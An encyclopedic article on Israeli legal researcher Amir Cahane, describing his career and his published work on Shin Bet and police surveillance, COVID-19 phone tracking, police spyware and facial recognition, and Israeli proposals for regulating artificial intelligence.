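# Amir Cahane: career and work on surveillance law and AI regulation in Israel

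## Training, posts and collaborators

Amir Cahane is an Israeli lawyer and doctoral researcher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He writes about surveillance law, privacy and the regulation of artificial intelligence, mostly in Israel, with other countries' laws for comparison. He trained in statistics before law, practised for a time as a lawyer for technology companies, and has worked in research since about 2017. His Hebrew books cover online surveillance (2019), its oversight (2020) and AI regulation (2023).

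His newest publications are about surveillance. In *Future Proofing Surveillance Law in Israel*, Cahane (July 2026) criticised a government bill that would widen the powers of the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service. In his doctorate, he examines whether existing human rights law protects people enough from surveillance technology.

Cahane has often written about the Shin Bet, officially called the Israel Security Agency (ISA) in English and also known in Israel as the Shabak or the General Security Service. He explained in *Israel's SIGINT Oversight Ecosystem* (2021) that its main tasks are counterterrorism and counterintelligence. (SIGINT, or signals intelligence, is intelligence from electronic devices and communications.) The Shin Bet is separate from the police, and from the Mossad and the army's Unit 8200, which collect signals intelligence abroad. In Israel's early years the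 government kept the Shin Bet's existence secret, and the ruling party used the service against political opponents. In the best-known case, two operatives were caught in January 1953 installing listening devices in the headquarters of Mapam, a rival party. A parliamentary subcommittee closed the matter with a two-line request that the services keep to matters directly concerning the country's security. Cahane adds in a footnote that some of the spying on Mapam had grounds, since a few of its members of parliament passed classified information to the Soviet Union.

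Communications metadata are the details of a communication other than its content, such as who took part, when and where. The Israeli statute on police access to metadata divides them into three kinds. Subscriber data cover a customer's name, address, identity number, payment details and device. Traffic data cover the type, time, length and volume of a communication and the parties to it. Location data show where the customer's device is. Surveillance laws tend to protect metadata less strictly than content, and Israel's do too, on the assumption that metadata reveal less. Cahane thinks technology is making that assumption less valid, because phones constantly generate metadata and computers can process them in bulk far more easily than conversations.

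### From statistics to law

Cahane's first degree was a BSc from Tel Aviv University. An early staff profile, the Federmann Cyber Security Center's *Amir Cahane*, lists the subject as "statistics and Operations Research and Management". The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Amir Cahane* lists it as "statistics and business management", and the Hebrew University's later profiles list it as "statistics and management". These are probably three renderings of one degree title. He then worked for several years as a statistician in the private sector, which the early profile mentions but the later ones omit.

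He studied law at the Interdisciplinary Center Herzliya, a private institution now called Reichman University. The early profile lists his degree as an LLB, and the later ones specify law and business. He also took a master's degree in law (LLM) at Cambridge and practised as an associate in what the Böll Foundation described as the high-tech department of a major Israeli law firm. None of the profiles names the firm or dates his studies or legal practice, and it is unclear whether he studied at Cambridge before or after practising.

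### Cyber rules for private companies

Cahane's first academic post was at the Cyber Law Program of the Hebrew University's Federmann Cyber Security Research Center. The program studies the law of cyber attacks, cybercrime, data sharing and surveillance, and advises on policy. According to the early profile, he worked there on cyber-protection regulation for the private sector.

In *Regulating Cyber Security Risks for Private Businesses*, an undated newsletter, the program's director, Yuval Shany, explained that the Israel National Cyber Directorate, the government's cyber-defence body, had asked the program to help evaluate a bill it was drafting on the security of private firms. Such a law might require companies to appoint a chief information security officer, adopt set standards and accept inspections. The program set up a research group under Yoav Dotan, a professor of public law, to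 compare foreign models and test the draft against theories of regulation.

Shany listed several difficulties. Parliament could give the whole field to one central cyber regulator or leave each sector to its existing regulator. The state would both regulate cyber security and provide it. The rules had to be compatible with privacy, and they might be out of date by the time they took effect. More than 100 people came to the group's first public event. Almost all accepted that some regulation was inevitable, because companies depend on suppliers whose security standards vary. They disagreed about how far it should go, who should pay and what legal form it should take.

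Shany named only Dotan as a member of the group, so Cahane's part in it is inferred from the matching subject. The work continued into late 2018. On November 25, the directorate, the program and two other institutes held a public conference on the draft law (Israel National Cyber Directorate, *The Challenges of Cyber Security Legislation*, 2018). Cahane's books are on other subjects, but two of the difficulties Shany raised come up again in Cahane's later work. The choice between one regulator and many is central to the debate on AI regulation, and the problem of rules that become outdated too quickly is the theme of his 2026 writing on the Shin Bet.

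### The Israel Democracy Institute

Cahane also worked on surveillance from the beginning. The Israel Democracy Institute (IDI), an independent, nonpartisan research institute in Jerusalem, employed him from 2017 to work on online surveillance law. In June 2017, the IDI and the Hebrew University's cyber center sponsored a workshop, *Regulation of Communication Networks Surveillance and the Principle of Proportionality*, on a project that Shany and Cahane ran. Proportionality is the legal principle that a state may limit a right only as far as a legitimate aim requires. They set out to find where that principle appears in surveillance laws, such as in limits on how long companies must keep data, or in duties to destroy data after use and to notify the people concerned.

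In *Does Israel Need New Online Surveillance Laws?*, published in a later newsletter, apparently from 2018, Shany reported that Cahane had finished the policy paper that became the 2019 book and had already begun the follow-up study on oversight. With the Human Rights Centre at the University of Essex, the program and the IDI had also held four workshops in Israel and Britain on Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 and the oversight body it created.

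The profiles disagree about the dates and titles of both posts. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's profile calls Cahane a "visiting scholar" at the Cyber Law Program since January 2018, while the others call him a "research fellow" and give no starting date. At the IDI he began as a research assistant and became a researcher. The Böll profile, which dates from soon after the 2020 book, says in the past tense that he spent three years there, which implies he left around 2020. But his author's note in the *University of New Hampshire Law Review* in May 2021 and *Confronting a blunt Tool*, a commentary he published on about:intel in June 2022, both describe him as an IDI researcher. The simplest explanation is that the foundation counted his years up to then and used the wrong tense, though he could also have left and returned.

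The Israel Democracy Institute's page *Adv. Amir Cahane* now lists him as a former researcher in its Democracy in the Information Age Program, so he seems to have left after June 2022. The exact date is not public.

### The doctorate

Cahane's doctoral research is part of Three Generations of Digital Human Rights, a Hebrew University project led by Shany and funded by the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union body that supports basic research. The project is named after a scheme by Shany and Dafna Dror-Shpoliansky, which the Max Planck Center for Democracy, Security, and Human Rights summarises in *Research*. The first generation consists of existing rights, such as privacy, adapted to life online. The second consists of new rights with no offline equivalent. The third extends protection to people's online personae and places obligations directly on companies as well as on states.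 Cahane tests the scheme on three subjects: intelligence from open sources and social media, encryption, and social scoring.

Cahane was familiar with encryption. The Federmann Cyber Security Center's *Current Research* lists him as the only person in charge of a project called Encryption Rights, and the Böll profile already included encryption, AI and surveillance among his interests.

The start date of Cahane's doctorate is unclear. The ERC project's profile, Three Generations of Digital Human Rights' *Amir Cahane*, describes the research on the three subjects but lists him as still working at the IDI. It includes only the 2019 and 2020 books, so it probably predates the 2023 book on AI. The Federmann Cyber Security Center's current profile, which includes the AI book, places the IDI job before his PhD studies. If both profiles are accurate, he joined the ERC project before enrolling as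 a doctoral student.

Cahane's most recent post is as a doctoral researcher at the Max Planck Center for Democracy, Security, and Human Rights. The center is a joint venture of the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law in Freiburg, Germany, and the Hebrew University's law faculty and Minerva Center for Human Rights. It studies how states can protect democracy and basic rights during conflict. The Hebrew University put the center's budget at five million euros over five years and called it the only Max Planck Center in Israel. Cahane listed both this post and the ERC one in his July 2026 article. The two posts seem to support a single piece of research, since the project under his name at the Max Planck Center covers the same three subjects.

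### Collaborators

Yuval Shany holds a chair in international law at the Hebrew University and is a former dean of its law faculty. According to the Federmann Cyber Security Center's *People* page, he sat on the United Nations Human Rights Committee from 2013 to 2020 and chaired it for part of that time. He has a position at every institution where Cahane has done research. He directs the Cyber Law Program, leads the ERC project, is a senior research fellow at the IDI and, according to the center's *People* page, is deputy co-director of the Max Planck Center for Democracy, Security, and Human Rights in Jerusalem. None of the profiles names Cahane's doctoral supervisor.

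The Federmann center credits Cahane and Shany with both surveillance books, but their roles in the first, *Regulation of Online Surveillance in Israeli Law and Comparative Law*, are less clear. The IDI's catalogue lists Cahane as author and Shany as supervisor of the full Hebrew text, but lists them as co-authors on the English abstract. In his newsletter, Shany credits Cahane with finalising the paper. Cahane seems to have done the research and most of the writing. The two also wrote a short IDI article arguing that Israel's security agencies have sweeping surveillance powers and face few checks.

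Cahane wrote *Human, Machine, State: Toward the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) with Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler, who has held positions at both the IDI and the Hebrew University. The Federmann center calls the book a comprehensive primer. The center's list of projects includes an AI policy document with a very similar title under Shwartz Altshuler's name alone, so the book may have started as her project. The two have also written together about surveillance. Of the nine articles on Cahane's IDI page, he wrote four alone, one with Shany and four with Shwartz Altshuler. The ones with Shwartz Altshuler deal with police use of facial recognition and spyware, the right of innocent people to know that the state has illegally watched them, and the case for a national privacy "czar".

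Two other colleagues work on related subjects. Dror-Shpoliansky is connected to Cahane through the theory of digital rights that his doctorate tests. Gadi Perl, the Federmann center's research coordinator, wrote a doctorate on AI regulation at the same law faculty and worked as an investigator at Israel's competition authority until 2022. Neither appears as a co-author in the Federmann center's or the IDI's lists of Cahane's work.

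### Where the work appears

The longest studies are the Hebrew books, which is an obstacle for readers who don't know Hebrew. The 308-page study from 2019 has only a 15-page abstract in English.

Cahane has published most of his English work in journals and on specialist websites. Besides the New Hampshire article, he published *The (Missed) Israeli Snowden Moment?* in the *International Journal of Intelligence and CounterIntelligence* in 2021. The title refers to Edward Snowden, the American contractor who exposed mass surveillance by US intelligence in 2013. Cahane's longest recent work on the Shin Bet's legal powers, *Future-Proofing Israeli Surveillance Law*, appeared in the *Israel Law Review* in 2026.

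He has published quicker commentary on Lawfare, an American website on national security law. *Expanding Surveillance Powers?* (2024) introduced foreign readers there to the Shin Bet bill about three months after the Ministry of Justice published it. He has also written for about:intel, a European forum on intelligence and surveillance, and for the blog of the *International Journal of Constitutional Law*. The July 2026 article on that blog condenses part of the *Israel Law Review* paper.

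## Surveillance by the Shin Bet and the police: writings to 2022

### The two Hebrew studies

Cahane's first book, the 2019 study of online surveillance law, compares Israel with the United States, Britain, Germany, India and the European Union. Shany concluded from the research that Israel lagged well behind most Western democracies, mainly in security work. A 2007 statute on police access to metadata was fairly modern, but the Shin Bet operated under much looser rules.

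A Times of Israel article by Surkes, *Israel needs new laws to limit intel services' powers to eavesdrop online*, reports Cahane and Shany's main findings. They found that Israeli law had no provisions on bulk collection, the gathering of huge amounts of communications data instead of targeting particular people. It set no limits on how long agencies could keep the data and barely dealt with data mining. Security agencies needed only a minister's permit to wiretap, and for some wiretaps not even that. The government had wide discretion over the detailed rules and kept them secret. Cahane and Shany accepted that secrecy helped agencies adapt to urgent operations, but it also prevented outsiders from checking whether the agencies' reading of the law was sound.

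They recommended that parliament ban bulk collection unless it was strictly necessary in specific circumstances, set retention periods, and regulate both the use of fake social media profiles and requests for data from companies such as Google and Facebook. Judges would be able to order a less invasive method. The heads of the security services would report the number of wiretaps to parliament every year, and an independent authority would supervise surveillance day to day. If the government considered such an authority too drastic, it could instead widen the powers of the Privacy Protection Authority, Israel's data protection regulator, or appoint an ombudsman.

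The 2020 book is about that supervisory authority. Cahane and Shany proposed an independent commission modelled on Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, with a quasi-judicial power to approve or refuse surveillance warrants. Cahane has repeated the proposal in nearly everything he has written on surveillance since.

### Section 11 and the Tool

When the 2019 book came out, the Israeli public did not know that the Shin Bet had been collecting metadata in bulk for most of two decades. The legal basis was public. It was Section 11 of the ISA Law, the 2002 statute that sets out the Shin Bet's tasks and powers. Section 11 lets the prime minister list the categories of data the service needs, which can include anything except the content of a conversation. Telephone and internet companies must then hand that data over. The prime minister's rules are secret. The head of the Shin Bet authorises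 use of the data without a judge's involvement, for up to six months at a time, can renew the authorisation indefinitely, and reports on it to the Attorney General every quarter. The police normally need a warrant for metadata, and since a Supreme Court ruling in 2012 they may collect it only about specific targets.

The drafters added section 11 after the bill's first reading, and it attracted little notice. Cahane quotes Avi Dichter, who headed the Shin Bet at the time, admitting ten years later that the service had tried to get it through "under the radar screen" because it could have caused trouble.

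On March 25, 2020, the journalists Ronen Bergman and Ido Shvartztuch revealed in the newspaper *Yediot Aharonot* that the Shin Bet had built a database known as the Tool. In the New Hampshire article, Cahane says it holds call records, phone locations, web browsing history and possibly other metadata. He thinks this range makes it much more effective than the American program that collected phone records in bulk. The journalists credited it with countless counterterrorism successes. Former Shin Bet employees told them that the service had severely punished a few early misuses, but Cahane notes that there is very little evidence of safeguards beyond their word. Other agencies had asked for access over the years but rarely got it. Proposals to use the Tool to track illegal immigrants, or to find out whether senior officials were leaking plans for a strike on Iran, were never carried out.

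### Tracking coronavirus carriers

The Ministry of Health was more successful. From March 2020, it sent the Shin Bet the name, identity number and phone number of people with the coronavirus. The Shin Bet used the Tool to find where each carrier's phone had been in the 14 days before diagnosis and who had been close to it. It then sent the ministry the carrier's route and the identity of each contact, with the time and place of the encounter. The ministry texted the contacts an order to isolate. The Shin Bet did not hand over raw metadata, approach citizens or enforce quarantine.

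Cahane pointed out in *The Collapsed Bridge Loan* (2021) that the Tool, unlike contact-tracing apps, works on the most basic mobile phone and does not need a willing user. By the end of May 2020 the ministry had issued 81,383 isolation orders based on the Tool's searches, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2020).

The legal basis for the surveillance changed repeatedly, and Cahane traced the early stages in *Who Will Watch the Watchmen?* (2020), a paper for the Heinrich Böll Foundation and the Israel Public Policy Institute.

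| Period | Legal basis | Who approved it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| From about March 9, 2020 | None | The Shin Bet's legal adviser and director | Two patients |
| March 16 to 31, 2020 | Emergency regulations | The cabinet | Confirmed carriers only, after a court order |
| March 31 to June 10, 2020 | Government resolution | The parliamentary Intelligence Subcommittee | 30 days, then short extensions |
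| July 2020 to July 2021 | Statute | Parliament | More than 200 new cases a day, or individual cases that ordinary tracing could not solve |
| Five days from late November 2021 | Emergency regulations | The cabinet | Omicron variant only |

On March 16, 2020, before the first regulations came out, Cahane argued in *The Chilling Effect* that the authorities should track carriers of the virus under the police metadata statute, which already covered saving lives and normally required a court order. He warned that talk of using tools from the "war on terror" framed an illness as a security matter and made it easier to give the job to the Shin Bet, which would work in secret and without a judge.

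The government first tried to use a clause of the ISA Law that lets the cabinet give the Shin Bet extra tasks with the Intelligence Subcommittee's approval. The subcommittee met hours before a newly elected parliament took its seats. It refused to approve the resolution without a thorough discussion, but ceased to exist before it could finish one, so the cabinet enacted emergency regulations overnight. Cahane noted in *The Israeli Emergency Regulations for Location Tracking of Coronavirus Carriers* (2020) that the regulations left the privacy safeguards to procedures that officials had yet to write.

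Civil society groups and activists challenged the regulations in *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister*. On March 19 the Supreme Court limited tracking to confirmed carriers and ordered it to stop within five days unless parliament formed its oversight committees. Parliament formed them in time.

In its full ruling on April 26, the court accepted that the later resolution had been valid while the danger was still unknown. It held that any longer program needed a statute, because parliament could not delegate such a decision to the cabinet and a subcommittee. Chief Justice Esther Hayut also called the violation of privacy severe, in non-binding remarks. But Chachko (2020), in *The Israeli Supreme Court Checks COVID-19 Electronic Surveillance*, observed that the court defined "national security" broadly in deciding when the cabinet could use the Shin Bet in a domestic crisis, and that it largely avoided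 binding limits on the trade-off between privacy and public safety.

Tracking lapsed in June, reportedly at the request of the Shin Bet's director. As cases rose again, Netanyahu pushed to restart it against the agency's wishes, Michigan Public (2020) reported. Parliament passed a temporary law on July 1 and a fuller one on July 20. Under the temporary law, the ministry had to investigate the first 200 new patients each day by ordinary means and could refer the rest to the Shin Bet. Cahane calculated in *Israel Reauthorizes Shin Bet's Coronavirus Location Tracking* that at 500 new cases a day the Shin Bet could track more than half of all new patients, and that on July 2 it could have tracked up to 80 percent. He was more worried that the statute would become a model for sending Shin Bet data to other authorities for other purposes.

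The Supreme Court voted six to one on March 1, 2021, to restrict the program, according to Israel in Geneva's *Surveillance Technology against COVID19*. From March 14 the Shin Bet could track only carriers who refused to cooperate with human investigators or said they had met nobody. The judges feared that the surveillance would become permanent and thought human tracers were more effective, NPR (2021) reported. They did not strike down the statute, according to Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021). A parliamentary committee ended the tracking later that month, according to Pearl Cohen's *Israeli High Court Orders Govt to Minimize Cellular Network Based Tracking*.

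COVID-19 location tracking came back in November 2021 for carriers of the omicron variant. Officials called the new emergency regulations a "bridge loan" until parliament could pass another law. The court, relying partly on classified data that the petitioners could not see, allowed the regulations because they were narrow and lasted only five days. The government let them expire on the day of the ruling. It said the tracking had helped, according to Ravia and Hammer (2021), in *Israeli Gov't Once Again Suspends COVID-19 Geolocation Surveillance*, and presented the decision as a professional one. Cahane thought the more likely reason was opposition to the next bill from a cross-party group of members of parliament.

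### Did the tracking work?

The government argued that speed and reach would save lives. Nadav Argaman, the head of the Shin Bet, acknowledged that the task was outside the agency's usual work but called it consistent with a mission of "saving lives", the Taipei Times (2020) reported. During the omicron wave, Israel Hayom's *As govt scrambles to contain omicron strain* (2021) quoted Sharon Elroi Preiss, the health ministry's director of public health services, explaining that phone data can be used to identify strangers who shared a bus with a carrier and whom the carrier cannot name.

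The best figures come from an October 2020 report by the State Comptroller, Israel's government auditor. For every 100 patients referred to it, the Shin Bet found about 28 further carriers. Only 3.5 percent of the people it identified as contacts had the virus, compared with nearly 24 percent of those identified by human investigators. The Shin Bet's two figures imply that it identified about eight contacts per patient. The Comptroller drew no direct conclusion about whether the Tool was effective.

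Cahane thinks the program was not very effective, and notes that the health ministry granted more than 63 percent of appeals against isolation orders. Some people complained that they had only spoken to a carrier on the phone. The appeals figure is weaker evidence than it looks, since people with good grounds were presumably the most likely to appeal. One would also expect a lower hit rate from a search for strangers on buses. The program did find carriers, but it also sent a great many healthy people into isolation, and the Comptroller's figures do not show how many of those carriers human investigators would have found anyway.

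Cahane also objected that, even if the Tool helped, the government had a legal duty to promote a voluntary alternative, and he thought its readiness to use the Shin Bet held back the development of one. The government's own app, Hamagen, had the approval of leading privacy experts, but its second version did badly and 40 percent of its users deleted it. That failure weakens the case for the app as a substitute, though Cahane blames parliament for not demanding that the government promote it harder.

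### How the overseers performed

The New Hampshire article uses the pandemic to test Israel's whole system of surveillance oversight, which outsiders can rarely observe. The Intelligence Subcommittee normally meets in secret and seems to focus on budgets and operational results. Courts hear about Shin Bet surveillance only if somebody petitions them, and people who do not know they are targets seldom do. The State Comptroller had never before published a review of signals intelligence by the intelligence agencies, and the Privacy Protection Authority had almost no power over them.

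Cahane measured the system against standards drawn largely from Sarah Eskens, Ot van Daalen and Nico van Eijk. They argue that oversight should be independent, expert, well funded and as open as security allows, that it should cover every stage of surveillance, and that some overseer should be able to stop an unlawful measure.

Parliament did well at first. The subcommittee opened most of its hearings to the public and invited privacy experts, and the legal safeguards improved with each version. The first draft resolution did not define the data the Shin Bet could use, while the final statute listed those data, created a right of appeal and required weekly reports. But the subcommittee was most independent when there was no governing coalition. Its chair, Gabi Ashkenazi, demanded proof that no alternative existed, then stopped insisting as coalition talks advanced, and later became foreign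 minister. The next chair, Zvi Hauser, favoured the tracking. Members drifted into discussing the number of nurses and the length of quarantine. The May 2020 proposal to restrict tracking to exceptional cases reportedly came from the Shin Bet itself.

The Attorney General's office helped draft the rules but let the first two searches go ahead without outside scrutiny. The Privacy Protection Authority missed the early hearings and attended only after a group of privacy experts complained to the justice minister. It then wrote seven opinions against the tracking by December 2020, but they had no visible effect because it had no veto. Cahane gives much of the credit to civil society groups. They brought the court cases, and their draft bill seems to have led to the duty to promote a civilian app. By November 2020 their experts felt so ignored that they boycotted the hearings.

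Cahane doubts that the improvements would carry over to ordinary surveillance. There was little need for secrecy, because a virus does not change its behaviour when a government explains its tracking methods. Members of parliament could also catch the virus and be tracked themselves, whereas they are very unlikely to become targets of counterterrorism surveillance. People give up rights more readily when they expect the loss to fall on someone else. The commission he and Shany had proposed could have vetoed the tracking, a power the privacy regulator lacked.

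### The missed Snowden moment

The debate of 2020 was about whether the Shin Bet should use the Tool against a virus. In *The (Missed) Israeli Snowden Moment?*, Cahane argued that parliament and the courts should have been just as firm about the database itself. The newspaper revelations could have led to a full reform of surveillance law, as he thinks Snowden's did elsewhere, but the overseers dealt with the new use and left the collection alone. (Campaigners later petitioned the Supreme Court against section 11, and the government proposed its own amendments to the ISA Law.)

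The Brookings commentary *Technosurveillance mission creep in Israel's COVID-19 response*, by Natan Sachs and Kevin Huggard, gives reasons why Israelis might tolerate such a database. Violence is a constant threat, and most Jewish Israelis are conscripted, which gives many people a personal stake in security institutions. Sachs and Huggard also point out that the Shin Bet developed the database especially to monitor Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza, which fits Cahane's point about who expects to bear the burden of surveillance.

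Cahane later returned to the episode in a Hebrew article, *עידן הזוחלים* (2025), whose title means "the age of reptiles" and puns on the Hebrew word for creeping. He describes the gradual authorisation of the tracking as a slower version of a common pattern, in which authorities generally start using an invasive technology with no legal power, or with a creative reading of an old one, and the question of authorisation comes up only after somebody finds out.

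### Phone searches and police spyware

In *Israeli Police* (2022), Cahane covered two events of January 2022. The first was a Supreme Court ruling on January 11 about phone searches. The case began in 2019, when a van with loudspeakers drove past the home of Shlomo Filber, a state witness in Netanyahu's corruption trial, broadcasting accusations that he was lying. Police questioned four of Netanyahu's advisers and asked to search their phones, but didn't tell them that they could refuse without it counting against them. The police applied for warrants only afterwards.

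The court decided that judges could normally hear such applications without the suspect present, because the suspect might destroy evidence, and that suspects could not appeal directly against a warrant. If a search was illegal, the trial court would decide whether to admit the evidence. The defendant has to show that the police obtained it unlawfully and that using it would unduly harm the right to a fair trial. By contrast, evidence from illegal wiretaps is inadmissible by default.

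A week later, on January 18, the business newspaper *Calcalist* reported that police had used spyware from the Israeli company NSO without warrants, including against leaders of protests against Netanyahu. NSO's best-known product, Pegasus, can remotely switch on a phone's microphone and camera, as Shwartz Altshuler (2023) explains in *Israel's Snowden Moment*. The police denied the report and said they acted lawfully and with warrants.

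Cahane cautioned that the claims might be untrue, but he saw a legal problem either way. If police used the spyware only to intercept calls and messages, they needed a warrant under the Wiretap Law. If they also copied data already stored on the phone, it was unclear what law allowed it, because the rules on phone searches cover devices that police openly seize. It was also unclear whether judges who signed wiretap warrants knew what software the police would use.

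In the Israel Democracy Institute's *NSO in Israel*, Cahane and Shwartz Altshuler called for a privacy "czar", an independent commission headed by someone with the legal standing of a senior judge and staffed by experts in law, intelligence and technology. It would inspect what the authorities collect and hear complaints from citizens and state employees. As a "double lock", police would also need its approval before asking a court for a surveillance order. The article overstates the phone-search ruling by describing it as allowing unlawfully obtained evidence, when the trial court decides whether to admit such evidence.

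They wanted the extra safeguard because they expected judges to approve nearly everything. In 2020 the courts rejected 26 of 3,692 wiretap requests, or 0.7 percent, according to The Jerusalem Post. The low rate could also mean that police prepare their requests well, and a commission could come to approve nearly everything too. Cahane would presumably answer that the commission's specialists would understand the technology better than a judge who sees one application at a time.

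*The Israeli Public Has a Right to Know About Illegal Surveillance* proposed that police notify surveillance targets once an operation ends, or as soon afterwards as notice would not endanger the investigation or human life, as German law requires. It also proposed that parliament revoke the sweeping exemption police have under the privacy statute, so that victims of illegal surveillance could sue.

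A Justice Ministry team under Deputy Attorney General Amit Merari reported in August 2022 that it had found no sign that police had hacked phones without a court order, which was the gravest allegation. It did find that police had taken kinds of data they had no authority to collect, so the uncertainty Cahane had identified about stored data was real. Merari later called the affair "a clear example" of how inadequate legal support can lead to violations of authority and rights, Bob and Breuer (2023) reported in *Pegasus affair shows Israel's judicial reform may violate privacy, deputy A-G says*. The government has since backed a bill on police use of spyware, but the Attorney General and the Public Defender's Office strongly oppose the bill, according to the German research institute GIGA.

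## Proposals for regulating AI in Israel, 2021 to 2023

### The bill on police facial recognition

In July 2021 the Israeli government published a draft bill on "special photography systems", which included cameras that recognise faces. Shwartz Altshuler and Cahane submitted an opinion against the bill the same month.

The bill grew out of a court case over Hawk-Eye, a system for reading licence plates that police were using without a law to authorise it. The Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI) and a privacy group petitioned the High Court, which ordered the state to regulate the system by statute. ACRI complained in *"Surveillance Law" Memorandum* that the government responded by seeking almost unrestricted police use of many other surveillance systems, some of them still in development.

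In *Biometric and Facial Recognition Bill*, Shwartz-Altshuler and Cahane objected that identifying a face is very different from identifying a licence plate. Facial recognition makes biased errors, and a system trained on biased records will lead police to over-police the same minorities again. The data can reveal much more than who was where, including people's moods and sexual orientation, and officials could misuse or leak it. People who fear that a camera will recognise them may stay away from protests. Because the cameras record everyone, police would also hold the kind of untargeted information that intelligence agencies and the army collect.

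They also said that systems claiming to predict violence from behaviour lack a proper scientific basis. This is somewhat at odds with the worry that the same cameras can detect people's moods, although a wrong guess about someone can do as much harm as a right one if police act on it.

Some of their criticisms were about careless drafting. The bill allowed facial recognition against crimes carrying more than seven years in prison and against other crimes listed in a fourth appendix, but the appendix was missing. It let police enforce bans on entering public places, a power they could use against demonstrators. It did not distinguish between investigating a crime and predicting one, and it included no evidence that police needed the technology or that it worked.

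In August 2021, the Privacy Protection Authority also warned that the bill would affect human rights besides privacy, because a permanent record of a person's movements reveals a great deal about them. When a ministerial committee debated the bill in 2022, Justice Minister Gideon Saar said that in fighting terror he took the invasion of privacy "with a grain of salt", according to Biometric Update's *Draft bill allows Israeli police access to face biometrics from public CCTV*. Only one minister voted against the bill.

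The bill stalled when the Knesset, Israel's parliament, dispersed that June, according to The Forward's *Israeli government pushes bill for facial recognition surveillance cameras in public spaces*. The next government revived it, and ministers approved a new version in September 2023 (Ravia and Hammer, 2023, *Israeli Legislation Committee Endorses a Bill for Facial Recognition Cameras*). The government presented the bill as a response to a wave of murders in Arab communities. It would let a senior officer approve facial recognition in an area for six months, and then for six more, where there was a high probability of serious danger to people or to state security, according to Biometric Update's *Proposal for Israeli police use of live public facial recognition*. That test seems more specific than the one Cahane had criticised, but the police would still approve their own use of the technology.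 An undated investigation, Shomrim's *Revealed*, found police operating 6,600 cameras in public spaces and planning 5,000 more, with facial recognition capabilities that no legislation had authorised.

### The opinion on the draft AI policy

On October 30, 2022, Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology published a draft policy on AI. It was the first time the government had sought public comment on AI principles, according to the minister's covering letter. The draft advised against a single AI law, as law.co.il's *Israel Innovation Authority Publishes Draft Policy for Regulation and Ethics* reported. The ministry preferred soft regulation, meaning ethical principles that companies adopt voluntarily. If binding rules proved necessary, each field's existing regulator would write them.

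On December 24, Cahane replied with an opinion in Hebrew, written jointly with Shwartz Altshuler, Gadi Perl of the Federmann center, and Ori Freiman of McMaster University in Canada. They called the draft thorough and professional but thought it came too late, because other governments had already moved from ethics to legislation while Israel was about to publish another list of principles.

Their case against voluntary ethics is about incentives. A company will readily follow a principle such as reliability, because customers want reliable products. It has less reason to follow a principle against discrimination if it sells a credit-scoring system whose workings nobody can inspect and which makes more money by discriminating. Large firms can also give up a controversial product more easily than a start-up that sells nothing else. In 2020 IBM, Microsoft and Amazon stopped or suspended selling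 facial recognition to police. (The opinion also names Apple, but the headlines it cites mention only the other three.) Clearview AI kept selling its product, and by 2021 police in at least 24 countries had used it. The opinion warns of "ethics washing", in which an industry encourages lofty debate about ethics to delay effective regulation.

The ministry's draft encouraged regulatory experiments. A common form is the sandbox, in which a regulator relaxes the rules for a company that is testing a product. Cahane and his colleagues also objected that sandboxes are much less attractive when there are no rules to relax.

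They also thought that Israel could not properly debate which uses of AI to ban until the government committed to binding law. In their view, some uses deserve a ban because they severely harm rights, and others because the technology is not ready. Their example of the latter was software that is supposed to recognise emotions, which Britain's information commissioner had warned against two months earlier. A ban on unready technology could end once the risks were better understood.

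They wanted Israel to adopt, at a minimum, the prohibitions in the European Union's draft AI Act, and singled out those on real-time biometric identification by police and social scoring by public authorities. Real-time biometric identification includes cameras that match the faces of passers-by against a watchlist, while social scoring rates people's trustworthiness by their behaviour. The only exception would be for national security, and security agencies would have to use such systems proportionately and only when needed. This was stricter in one respect than the European draft, which also let police use real-time identification to look for missing children and for suspects in serious crimes.

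The opinion uses coronavirus tracking to explain why the exception must be narrow. Israeli privacy and cyber law already tends to exempt the security agencies or hold them to looser rules. During the pandemic, the government used counterterrorism surveillance for plainly civilian purposes, and the authors thought it had also been tempted to use AI to give every citizen a coronavirus risk score. They cite a news report that the health ministry had worked with NSO on such a rating. If a government can describe an illness as a security matter, a ban with broad security exemptions will prevent little. The agencies could lawfully build a system forbidden to everyone else, and civilian authorities could use it later.

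This is a good argument, but it also applies to the paper's own exception. The paper does not specify who would decide whether a use is proportionate, or whether a threat is really about national security. Cahane had proposed an independent commission to make such decisions in surveillance law, and something similar seems necessary here.

They also favored following Europe because Israeli exporters must meet foreign standards anyway, so weak rules at home would mainly leave Israelis less protected than foreign customers. Israel could become a technological "backyard" where companies develop systems that other countries ban. The opinion cites a 2022 study by Elad Yom-Tov and Yishai Ofran, which found that stricter data protection in Europe and California was associated with clinical trials moving to countries with weaker protection. It also notes that Israel's privacy regulator had considered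 giving data from the EU better protection than data about Israelis.

The draft policy covered only the private sector. The opinion called this wrong and inefficient, because public bodies also buy and use AI, and their decisions about welfare, tax, policing and court cases can change a person's life. The two sectors also influence each other, since the state's tender requirements shape what companies build, and government offices use products made for companies. The opinion called for the Ministry of Justice to lead the legislation, because the innovation ministry exists to promote industry.

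They recommended combining cross-sector and sector-specific regulation. A general law could, for example, require every AI system that talks to people to identify itself as a machine, or create a register of government systems. Sector rules can be more exact. For example, New York City requires independent bias audits of software used in hiring, and Illinois requires employers to tell applicants when AI assesses their video interviews. But if each regulator works alone, two of them may set contradictory rules for the same technology, and some products will fall outside every regulator's field. Regulators with a poor understanding of technology would also lag behind the others.

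### The American Blueprint

In October 2022, the same month as the Israeli draft, the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Cahane and Dror-Shpoliansky analysed it in a Hebrew article of May 18, 2023, whose title asks whether there are human rights in AI. The Blueprint has five principles for automated systems:

- Systems should be safe and effective, with testing before release and monitoring afterwards.
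- They should not discriminate, and their makers should actively check for unequal effects on protected groups.
- They should protect personal data by design and rely on consent where possible.
- People should know when an automated system is in use and get a plain explanation of how it contributed to a decision.
- People should be able to opt for a human decision where appropriate, and reach a human being when a system fails or they want to contest its result.

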